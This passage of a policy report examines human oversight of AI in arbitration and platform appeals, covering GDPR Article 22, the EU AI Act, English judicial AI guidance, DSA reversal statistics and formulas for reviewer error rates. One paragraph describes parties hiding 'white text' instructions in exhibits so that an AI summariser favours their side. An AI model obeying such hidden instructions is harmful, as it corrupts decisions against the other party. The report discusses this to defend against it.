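The AI's draft, the arbitrator's notes and the times she opened each document are better evidence, but the parties usually can't get them. The secrecy of deliberations, which Sheehan treated as a reason not to delegate, also protects an arbitrator from questions about whether she delegated. In practice, a party can prove delegation only if the platform records how the arbitrator worked and someone outside the platform can see the record.

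### Article 22 of the European data protection regulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation that controls the data;
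- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An operator can therefore comply either by using human review, so that the decision is not solely automated, or by automating the decision under one of the exceptions and offering a human appeal.

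European data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar statutory test, "meaningful human involvement".

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA calculated and a bank used to decide whether to lend. The court held that a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, AI drafts that reviewers almost always approve might count as automated decisions even though a person signs each one. The analogy isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, while a platform usually employs its own reviewers.

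Article 22 does not cover every automated decision in a dispute. It protects only individuals, so a drywall subcontractor who trades as a company has no claim under it. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects. A binding award for $40,000 plainly has legal effects. Refusing a $60 refund for a lamp may not be significant enough, but suspending the account of someone who sells lamps for a living probably is.

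The rules on explanation also give operators a reason to claim that a human reviews their decisions. A person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. An operator that claims to have a human reviewer can refuse, and the person must then dispute that the review was real before getting the information that might show it wasn't. The operator must still be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's basic principles, and the guidelines advise it to record how far people are involved and at what stage, which a regulator can ask to see even if a party can't.

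In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. The change would make it easier to defend automated decisions that can be appealed to a person.

### The AI Act from December 2027

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a set of facts. It also covers systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The recital also excludes purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments.

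A system that drafts arbitral awards clearly falls within this description, but a program that only transcribes hearings probably doesn't. It is uncertain whether a marketplace's own complaints team counts as alternative dispute resolution, since the recital refers to dispute resolution bodies. An American service can fall under the Act if people in the EU use its output.

Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

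- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system.

The reviewer must be able to do these things, but the article doesn't require her to do them in every case. A developer could meet much of it by providing clear instructions and an "edit" button, even if nobody uses the button. Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, tell individuals that it is using the system in decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

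Article 86 of the EU AI Act could help a party who suspects that an arbitrator left the decision to an AI. It gives anyone harmed by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in it. Unlike under the GDPR, the party doesn't have to show that the decision was solely automated. But the organisation that made the decision provides the explanation, and a claim that an arbitrator reviewed the AI's draft would be hard to disprove without the logs.

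The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, and AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same date for systems listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reproduces the amending law's title, which doesn't list the GDPR among the regulations it changes.

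Under the AI Act's transitional rule, systems already in use when the duties begin to apply generally fall under them only if their design later changes significantly. An operator that upgrades its model every few months should assume that one of the upgrades will count as a significant change.

### Judges who use AI

The judiciary of England and Wales holds its own members to a stricter standard than Article 14. Sir Colin Birss, its lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's main rule that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI also may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's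 reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

The ban on displacing the judge's reasoning is the more demanding of the two, because a judge could review, verify and approve a complete draft judgment and still be approving reasoning that was not her own. Under this standard, English courts couldn't adopt a system like the AI Arbitrator.

Some permitted uses of AI are closer to prohibited ones than they look. Courts have run pilots in which AI summarised documents and built chronologies, and both tasks involve choosing which facts to include. The pilots also examined how much human checking the output needs, which designers of hybrid systems want to know.

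According to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*, earlier guidance for judges, from October 2025, warned about "white text", meaning words in a document that software can read but a person can't see. A party could hide an instruction in an exhibit telling the AI to favour his side. An arbitrator who read only the AI's summary would have no way to notice, so a platform should remove or flag hidden text before the AI reads the file.

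In England, witnesses may soon have to disclose more about their use of AI than judges do. In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Under the judiciary's original 2023 guidance, judges generally didn't have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

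In the United States, a litigant can't recover damages from a judge even if the judge left a ruling to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada state judge who had ruled on motions in his family court case. He alleged that she had "relied wholly on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*). He argued that the ruling was therefore not a judicial act and that she had no immunity.

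A federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. Courts decide whether something is a judicial act partly by asking whether it is a normal part of a judge's job and concerns a case before that judge. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* explains that ruling on a pending case clearly qualifies, and that Navarro didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI or was allowed to. FindLaw also describes Navarro's dismissal as narrow.

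The Nevada and Quebec rulings are compatible because the court in Navarro held only that a litigant can't sue the judge for damages, while the court in Sheehan held that an award couldn't stand. American courts generally give arbitrators similar immunity, so a party who suspects delegation has to challenge the decision, with evidence of how the arbitrator reached it.

### What a reviewer should do and record

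Between them, these rules suggest a short list of steps for the arbitrator in the drywall case. No single law requires all of them.

| What she does | What the platform records | Rule it helps to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the contract, the text messages and both sides' submissions | When she opened each document, and whether the AI's analysis came first | The arbitrator whom the parties chose must decide (Quebec) |
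| Writes a provisional answer to each issue, with a reason | A dated note that she can't later overwrite | AI must not displace her reasoning (Quebec, England and Wales) |
| Opens every authority and exhibit on which the draft relies | A mark against each one | She must verify AI output (Quebec, England and Wales) |
| Accepts, changes or rejects each finding | The AI's draft, the signed award and the differences | She must have real power to change the result (GDPR, AI Act) |
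| States which AI tools she used and for what | A short statement in the award | Parties must know the AI's role (AI Act) |

Such a log can disprove a review more easily than it can prove one, because an arbitrator can open a 60-page contract without reading it. If the log shows that she opened only the draft and signed it four minutes later, the losing party has the evidence that LaPaglia lacked. The log also protects careful arbitrators. If Jeanniot's account is true, a dated copy of his award from before he used the AI tool would have been strong evidence that he had made the decision himself.

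The platform could send the parties the list of documents and times with the award, since the list doesn't show what the arbitrator thought. Her notes and the AI's draft should stay sealed unless a court orders their release. The platform should keep all of these records until any challenge to the award has ended. Six months, the AI Act's minimum for system logs, would have been too short in Quebec, where the court heard the case more than seven months after the award.

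Arbitration Matters recommends that parties agree in their contract's arbitration clause on how AI may be used and whether that use must be disclosed. Mayer Brown prefers to leave this until a dispute begins, because the technology changes so quickly. Either approach works for two companies with lawyers. But a customer who clicks "accept" on a website's terms cannot negotiate at either stage, so in consumer disputes the duty to keep and disclose a log has to come from the institution's rules or from the law.

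The full list would be excessive for a dispute over a $60 lamp. The platform could instead automatically record whether the reviewer opened the carrier's scan before approving the refusal, and whether she changed anything.

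## Handling appeals and reading reversal rates

When software makes the first decision, a person may not look at the case until someone appeals. The largest body of data on such appeals comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms that has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA disputes concern removed posts, closed accounts and reported content that stayed online, rather than refunds. But as in many online disputes over money, software decides huge numbers of them and only some of the losers object.

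The reversal rate, which officials and appeal bodies often quote, is the share of these appeals that succeed. It leaves out errors that nobody appealed, so those have to be measured separately.

### Two chances to appeal

If a woman who sells second-hand lamps on Facebook loses her account, she can complain to Facebook for free, and Article 20 of the DSA forbids the platform to decide her complaint by automated means alone. She can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine of these, and she may choose any that covers her platform, her kind of dispute and her language. She usually pays little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if she wins. The ruling does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith.

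A user who reported a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up. These users complain that the software removed too little, whereas users whose posts were taken down complain that it removed too much.

### How much of the work software does

TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content in the second half of 2025 before any person had reviewed it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives figures for the EU in the first half of that year:

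| Facebook's decision | Number | Automated | Complaints | Complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a post, comment or photo | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.25 million | 35% |
| Removed a Marketplace listing | 10.1 million | 52% | 141,000 | 8% |
| Closed an account | 108.7 million | 97% | 3.8 million | 23% |

(Some of the complaints concern earlier decisions, so the percentages in the last column are approximate.)

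Comparing platforms is harder, because the public database in which they must record each restriction does not reliably show which platform relies most on software. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million of these records with the platforms' own reports. TikTok marked 91 percent of its records as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its records as free of automation but processed them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible.

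Because of the ban in Article 20, software should decide no complaints, but platforms answer them so fast that it is fair to ask what the human does. Meta's median time was 0.9 hours. In tests for *Rights without reach*, a report by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, X answered 88 percent of complaints within an hour. TikTok answered 76 percent of its complaints in 2024 after exactly 30 minutes. HateAid takes these patterns as signs of automation, which may be right, but TikTok's pattern could also come from software that released human decisions in half-hourly batches.

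The need for speed doesn't rule out human review, either. In six months, Facebook users in the EU filed about 8 million complaints about removed posts, closed accounts and rejected reports. Around 150 full-time employees could spend one minute on each complaint over the same period. This might satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions, but a one-minute review would catch only obvious mistakes.

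### Thirty percent of 165 million

Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. These totals come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Figures for single half-years are somewhat higher:

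| Period | Coverage | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | Removals by TikTok and Meta | 16 million | 35% |
| First half of 2025 | Posts, comments and photos that Facebook removed | 2.25 million | 35% |
| Second half of 2025 | Very large platforms that reported outcomes | 45.3 million | 39% |

The 2024 figures come from a Commission spokesperson quoted in PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. The late 2025 figures come from *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, in which Maynard added up the first reports that platforms had to file on a common template. The rows cover different companies and decisions, so they don't show that reversals are becoming more common.

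Reversal rates also vary widely around the average. In the second half of 2025, the online shop SHEIN reversed its original decision in 93.5 percent of the complaints it ruled on, Amazon in 67.1 percent, TikTok in 46.2 percent and YouTube in 9.6 percent. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes.

Maynard calls the reversal rate "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate". But platforms reverse decisions for several reasons, and only some of them involve an error. A seller might get her listing back by sending a safety certificate that was missing from the file, in which case the software may have been right to remove it. A platform may also give in because arguing costs more than restoring a post. An operator should record a reason for every reversal:

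| Reason for the reversal | Was the first decision wrong? |
|---|---|
| A person reached a different result on the same file | Probably |
| The appeal brought new evidence | Not necessarily, on the file the software had |
| The operator changed its rules | Not under the old rules |
| The other side sent no material | Unknown |
| The system grants such appeals automatically, as eBay's did for first strikes | Unknown |

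### When the platform sends nothing

Most reversals at Appeals Centre Europe happen because the platform didn't send the disputed content. The centre, a certified non-profit body in Dublin, covers six social media platforms and checks whether they followed their own rules. If a platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a "default decision" for the user, similar to a default judgment.

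Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. The centre had decided 10,285 by the end of March. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases after reviewing the content, upheld it in 1,193, and issued 7,378 default decisions. Counting default decisions as losses, platforms lost 88 percent of all decisions but 59 percent of those in which the centre reviewed the content.

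| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Platform lost after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| A removed post | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A post left online | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

Suspended users can lose their contacts or their income, but the centre could examine almost none of the suspensions. It asks platforms for the last piece of content that broke the rules, and they often reply that they can't find it or send something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. A lamp seller in this position wins her case without anyone considering whether Facebook was right to suspend her, and she may still have no account.

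Counting the default decisions as platform errors would be a mistake. If the suspensions that were not reviewed resembled those that were, about two-thirds of those who won by default would have lost on the merits. That is only a guess, because platforms may have sent material mainly in cases where they had a good defence.

The centre can examine posts that stay online more easily because it can open the link itself. The 63 percent reversal rate for these posts has a different weakness, because about half of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote media diversity. The centre agreed with these organisations 68 percent of the time and with everyone else roughly 58 percent of the time. Organisations that pick out clear violations will push the rate up regardless of how well the software performs on ordinary posts.

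Default decisions probably also explain an apparent jump in how often platforms' decisions are overturned. The European Commission reported that outside bodies overturned 52 percent of closed cases in the first half of 2025. Maynard's figure for the second half is 85.5 percent of 7,770 decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) shows that the centre started issuing default decisions in large numbers in August 2025. Its reversal rate after review rose much less, from about 52 percent in that report to 59 percent in the next. Maynard wonders whether stronger cases survive to this stage or whether platforms review their own decisions too generously.

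User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, has the same problem. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply that content, it based 66 percent of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the complainant.

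### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. They put the overall "effectiveness" of User Rights' proceedings at 64.9 percent. The rate was nearly 90 percent for TikTok and about 13 percent for Meta's platforms.

The 64.9 percent figure counts every case that ended as User Rights thought it should, including those in which the platform had nothing to carry out because it had backed down early or User Rights had agreed with it. So it doesn't show how often platforms obeyed rulings against them. A second measure counts only cases in which complainants got what they wanted, through an early reversal or a ruling that the platform carried out. That rate was 69 percent for TikTok, 53 percent for LinkedIn and below 7 percent for Meta.

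An invented set of 100 cases shows how far these measures can differ from compliance. The platform backs down early in 30, the outside body agrees with it in 20 and rules against it in 50, and the platform carries out 15 of those 50 rulings:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that ended as the body thought right | (30 + 20 + 15) ÷ 100 | 65% |
| Complainants who got what they wanted | (30 + 15) ÷ 100 | 45% |
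| Adverse rulings that the platform carried out | 15 ÷ 50 | 30% |

Only the last row shows whether a non-binding ruling has any effect. Meta's 13 percent is especially poor because Meta gets credit under this measure even for cases it got right.

Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate a compliance rate because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did after its decisions. It knows of only a handful of posts that platforms removed after its 1,000 or so decisions for the three organisations. In one group of disputes over racist Instagram comments about footballers, it ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the posts stayed up.

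HateAid's tests measure compliance on a small scale. Between October 2024 and July 2025, it brought 50 cases before four outside bodies. Half were still undecided after 90 days, the normal limit. Of the 25 decisions, 20 confirmed that the content was illegal, and platforms removed it in about 65 percent of those cases, or 13. None of the decisions concerned Facebook or X, so the result doesn't cover two of the five platforms HateAid tested.

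### Complaints about posts that lawyers had already checked

HateAid's other results help show whether internal complaints catch mistakes. Its lawyers selected 301 posts that they considered very likely illegal, including incitement to hatred and defamation, and reported them to the five platforms. The platforms removed 44 percent after a simple report in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. HateAid then filed 134 internal complaints about posts that stayed up. The success rate of these complaints fell from 24 percent in 2024 to 7.2 percent in 2025.

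If the lawyers were right, complaints failed to correct about three-quarters of these mistakes in 2024 and more than nine in ten in 2025. Meta decided complaints much faster in the second year and rejected nearly all of them. The low reversal rate here mostly reflects reviews that repeated the errors in the first decisions, though an operator could present it as proof that those decisions were good.

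The sample is small and unrepresentative, as HateAid acknowledges, and the organisation campaigns for stricter enforcement. A court might also have disagreed with its lawyers on some posts. The method is still sound because the lawyers decide the right answer before the platform does, so the success rate measures the complaint system and not just the mix of people who chose to complain.

### The errors that nobody appeals

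An operator can estimate its total errors by combining its appeal data with a random audit. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions and parties appeal 400 of them (4 percent). If 40 percent of those appeals succeed, they reveal 160 errors. The operator then randomly picks 400 of the 9,600 unappealed decisions and has someone decide them afresh. If 20 of these (5 percent) turn out to be wrong, about 480 of the 9,600 are probably wrong too.

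The system therefore made about 640 errors, and appeals caught a quarter of them. Its error rate was 6.4 percent, compared with a reversal rate of 40 percent. In general:

total error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

share of errors caught = a × r ÷ (a × r + (1 − a) × u)

Here a is the appeal rate, r is the reversal rate and u is the error rate in the audit of unappealed decisions. The formula depends on several assumptions:

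- **Every reversal corrects an error.** If 130 of the 160 reversals were default decisions, roughly the proportion at Appeals Centre Europe, appeals confirmed only 30 errors.
- **Every rejected appeal was rightly rejected.** If the appeal stage misses half of the errors it sees, another 160 remain among the 240 rejected appeals. The total rises to 800, and appeals caught 20 percent. The operator should therefore audit some rejected appeals too.
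- **The sample is random.** Auditing only large claims, or only cases where the model was unsure, gives a rate for those cases alone. The time for appealing must also have passed.
- **The auditors are right.** If they wrongly fault 2 percent of correct decisions, about 8 of their 20 "errors" are false alarms, and the estimate falls from 480 to about 290. A second person should decide the disputed files without knowing what the first one thought.

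Even when all of these hold, a sample of 400 leaves a wide margin of error. The true error rate among unappealed decisions could plausibly be from 3.3 to 7.6 percent, which means 310 to 730 hidden errors. Appeals would then have caught between 18 and 34 percent of all errors. The estimate is precise enough to show that most errors went uncorrected, but not to detect a small improvement from one quarter to the next.

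The auditors should also see evidence that wasn't in the file the software used. If a carrier's scan at the right postcode led to a wrong decision by the software, it can just as easily mislead an auditor. For some of the sampled cases, the operator needs to contact the losing party and ask what happened.

By the same formula, a falling reversal rate can mean that appeals are catching more errors. Suppose the operator makes appealing easier, and 600 more people appeal, 60 of them against wrong decisions. The reversal rate drops from 40 to 22 percent, because 220 of 1,000 appeals now succeed. But appeals catch 220 of the 640 errors, or 34 percent instead of 25.

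### What the platforms' own figures imply

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the items Meta removed worldwide was removed by mistake. At that rate, Facebook's 23.8 million removals in the EU over six months would include up to 2.4 million errors. Facebook restored 786,000 items after complaints. If each restoration corrected an error, complaints fixed about a third of them. This is only a rough estimate, because the error rate and the EU figures cover different places and periods, and Meta decides what counts as a mistake. Still, it suggests that fewer than 35 percent of removals were wrong and that complaints left many errors uncorrected.

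Meta also reports an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later undoes. The rate was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together, though Meta warns that it sometimes undoes actions that were not errors and fails to undo some that were. For posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, with Italian at 23.1 percent. Every language is above the overall figure, probably because that figure also includes millions of closed accounts whose owners never complained. The high Italian rate could mean that the software makes more mistakes in Italian or that Italian speakers complain more often. An audit of a few hundred posts in each language would help to distinguish between these explanations.

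TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. It reports that 97.6 percent of its automated removals were correct. If that rate held for all 259 million actions it took on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, about 6.2 million were wrong. But TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in that period. Perhaps many reversals did not correct errors, or the complaints included decisions that the estimate doesn't cover. TikTok may also have based its accuracy figure partly on appeals, in which case it would have counted decisions that nobody appealed as correct.

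Overall accuracy can be even less informative when violations are rare, because a program that removes nothing will be right about nearly every post. Trujillo and colleagues list YouTube's self-reported accuracy for user content as 98.9 percent and its recall, the share of violations that the software catches, as 0.15 percent. The recall is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently from other platforms, but a reader who saw only the accuracy figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

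### Who can appeal, and how they find out

If only one side can appeal, appeals will reveal only one kind of error. The DSA lets both the user who posted the content and the user who reported it appeal, and Appeals Centre Europe found many mistakes in both kinds of appeal. A marketplace should similarly let sellers appeal refunds and buyers appeal refusals, and report the two reversal rates separately.

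People may not appeal even when it is free. In the second half of 2025, platforms decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every dispute that reached an outside body. Some users were presumably satisfied, but others didn't know the bodies existed. Appeals Centre Europe received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in its first seven months of covering the platform, which has about 85 million monthly users in the EU. HateAid found that TikTok and X acknowledged reports without giving a reference number, so someone who had filed several couldn't tell which report each acknowledgement was for. The notice of a decision should identify the case, give the reason and include a link that opens the appeal with the file already attached.

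Penalties for unfounded appeals can discourage good appeals too. The DSA allows platforms to suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints, and YouTube did so about 1.5 million times in six months. YouTube reversed far fewer decisions after complaints than TikTok did. It may receive more bad complaints, or it may reject too many and then punish people for persisting. Before using such penalties, an operator should have someone independent review a sample of the complaints it judged unfounded and decide them again.

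### What the appeal body can see

According to EUbusiness, the European Commission has preliminarily found that appeals on Facebook and Instagram do not appear to let users add explanations or evidence. If so, a lamp seller whose account Facebook closed for fraud could not submit her receipts on appeal. Without new evidence, an appeal loses one of its main advantages over human review.

Outside appeal bodies depend on the platform for the case file. YouTube at first sent Appeals Centre Europe nothing, arguing that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for users' data, according to *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (The Sun (Malaysia), 2025). The two later signed an agreement, and YouTube began to send content. An operator can avoid this delay by saving the evidence, the rule and the model's output in one file at the time of the decision, in a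 form that an outsider may lawfully read. Eder and colleagues point out that some platforms can't supply the material because their own systems don't track a decision from start to finish.

Default decisions are a reasonable response to a party that withholds evidence, but they work only if that party must comply with them. If a marketplace had to restore a seller's account whenever the marketplace failed to produce the file, it would soon start keeping files. Under the DSA, the platform can ignore the ruling, so the user gains very little and the platform has little reason to produce evidence next time.

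### Binding rulings and changes to the software

Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that non-binding rulings still matter. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an obvious interest in this view. His main reason is that many rulings together reveal patterns, such as hate speech in one language that a platform repeatedly leaves online. Regulators can use these patterns to check whether a platform is managing its risks.

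That may help future users, but it does little for someone who has won and still can't open her account. For disputes over money or access, a binding ruling is the better choice when the operator can carry it out itself. Where the law or the contract rules that out, the operator could promise either to comply within a fixed time or to give the user written reasons for refusing. It could then publish its compliance rate, counting only rulings against it.

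A reversal can help many more people if it also changes the software. Meta keeps a list of known violations and removes new posts that match an entry. If an entry attracts an abnormal number of appeals, employees review it again. One wrong entry can cause thousands of posts to be removed, so correcting it also helps people who never appealed.

In the first half of 2025, users complained about 41,393 of Facebook's "cybersecurity" removals, and Facebook restored 38,730 of the items, or 94 percent. A rate that high suggests that a faulty rule may have caused many of the removals. But Facebook had removed about 1.58 million items in this category, and more than 1.5 million of them drew no complaint. People with a good case may have been the most likely to complain, so the removals nobody complained about could be mostly correct. Checking a random sample of 400 of these would take one person less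 than two weeks at ten minutes each. If many were wrong, Facebook could restore the other items that the same rule had removed without waiting for complaints.

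## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

Appeals miss the errors that nobody challenges. A human who reviews every draft decision before the platform issues it could catch more of them, but she can also make a correct draft wrong. An operator has to count both the errors she corrects and the errors she introduces to know whether she improves the results.

### Errors fixed and errors added

The effect of review depends on three rates:

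- **e** is the AI's error rate, the share of its drafts that reach the wrong outcome.
- **d** is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that she corrects.
- **f** is the share of correct drafts that she wrongly changes.

The error rate after review is then:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an algorithm decides a share e of cases wrongly, and a human reviewer corrects a share d of those errors but wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, where the first term covers the errors she misses and the second covers the errors she adds. Review helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, so ed must exceed (1 − e)f.

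Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 decisions and gets 60 of them wrong. Two reviewers, Anna and Beth, each check the same drafts:

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts corrected | 30 of 60 (d = 50%) | 6 of 60 (d = 10%) |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 19 of 940 (f = 2.0%) | 43 of 940 (f = 4.6%) |
| Override rate | 49 of 1,000 = 4.9% | 49 of 1,000 = 4.9% |
| Errors after review | 30 + 19 = 49 | 54 + 43 = 97 |

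The override rate makes Anna and Beth look equally good. In fact, Anna removes 11 errors on balance, while Beth adds 37, and the operator would do better to issue the drafts without her. (The formula assumes that each dispute has only two possible outcomes. When the decision is an amount of money, a reviewer can also replace one wrong figure with another.)

Whether Anna helps also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the operator upgrades to a model that gets only 10 of 1,000 drafts wrong, and her two rates stay the same. She corrects 5 errors and spoils about 20 correct drafts, which leaves about 25 errors instead of 10. So an operator that has shown its reviewers help needs to check again after a major upgrade.

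A human reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that people checking matches proposed by face recognition software caught many false matches, but their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest security setting. The faces in false matches that get through a strict setting probably look more alike, so reviewers are left with the hardest cases.

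Some errors also matter more than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) works through an example in which language models checked 1,000 pieces of work, half of them flawed. Giving the models a detailed record of how the work was done prevented 7 missed errors but caused 105 more false alarms. Providing the record was worthwhile only if a missed error was at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Human reviewers would have different error rates, but an operator can do the same calculation for them.

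### Law students checking default judgments

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a small-claims platform, on default judgments in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. They spend an average of four minutes checking a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements.

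The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Three trained law students checked each case independently, taking 14.1 minutes each on average, and the majority's answer counted as correct. By that standard, the court should not have granted judgment in 4 percent of the cases, for example because the debt was too old, and should have granted a smaller judgment in 10 percent. In a random sample of requests, the court had granted all six that it should have rejected outright. No AI took part in those decisions, so human checks can fail even when reviewers have no AI to rely on too heavily.

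The experiment itself used 66 other law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to 10 minutes per case. Some worked alone. Others had an AI assistant that marked each requirement as satisfied or not and linked to the passage it relied on. Averaging the published results for the seven requirements gives:

| Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| AI assistant alone | 92.7% |
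| Students with the AI assistant | 93.7% |

Students with the assistant were also faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

The main finding is that AI improved the students' work by 5.3 percentage points. An operator that already has an AI system needs to know how much a student checking the AI's work improves on the AI alone. That gain was only about 1 point, and the researchers could not rule out chance.

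Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but the error rate fell only from 7.3 percent to 6.3 percent. Catching more than half of the mistakes and introducing no new ones would have cut it to below 3.7 percent, so the students must also have changed roughly 3 percent or more of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. On one requirement, whether the request matched the original complaint, the students with AI did slightly worse than the AI alone.

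These reviewers were beginners who had an explicit checklist and more time than court staff, and they reviewed only 12 cases each. A reviewer on her five-hundredth case may know more but pay less attention. The researchers are planning a year-long study in the court, which should help show which effect is stronger.

### What judges do with algorithmic advice

Most research on real judges concerns risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this work in *Man and Machine*. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw a score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw no score. The judges were not rubber-stamping the advice, but departing from it did not measurably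 improve their decisions.

But individual judges differ. In one study in the review, Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of the 62 judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak indicator of the risk of misconduct. An average across all reviewers could hide both an Anna and a Beth, so an operator should estimate d and f for each reviewer once it has enough cases.

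Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on algorithms. One study found that algorithmic advice had less influence over time. These findings are reassuring about risk scores, but they may not apply to AI drafts. A judge who receives a score still has to decide the case and explain the decision, whereas an arbitrator who receives a draft award already has a decision and an explanation, and can simply sign it.

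*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes an experiment in Pakistan that randomly gave some of 1,559 trial judges access to JudgeGPT, an AI assistant that helps with drafting. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and training in its use, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals are weak evidence that judges caught the AI's errors. The training also led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions. This shift may have helped, because answers to such questions take more work to check.

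### How a draft influences the reviewer

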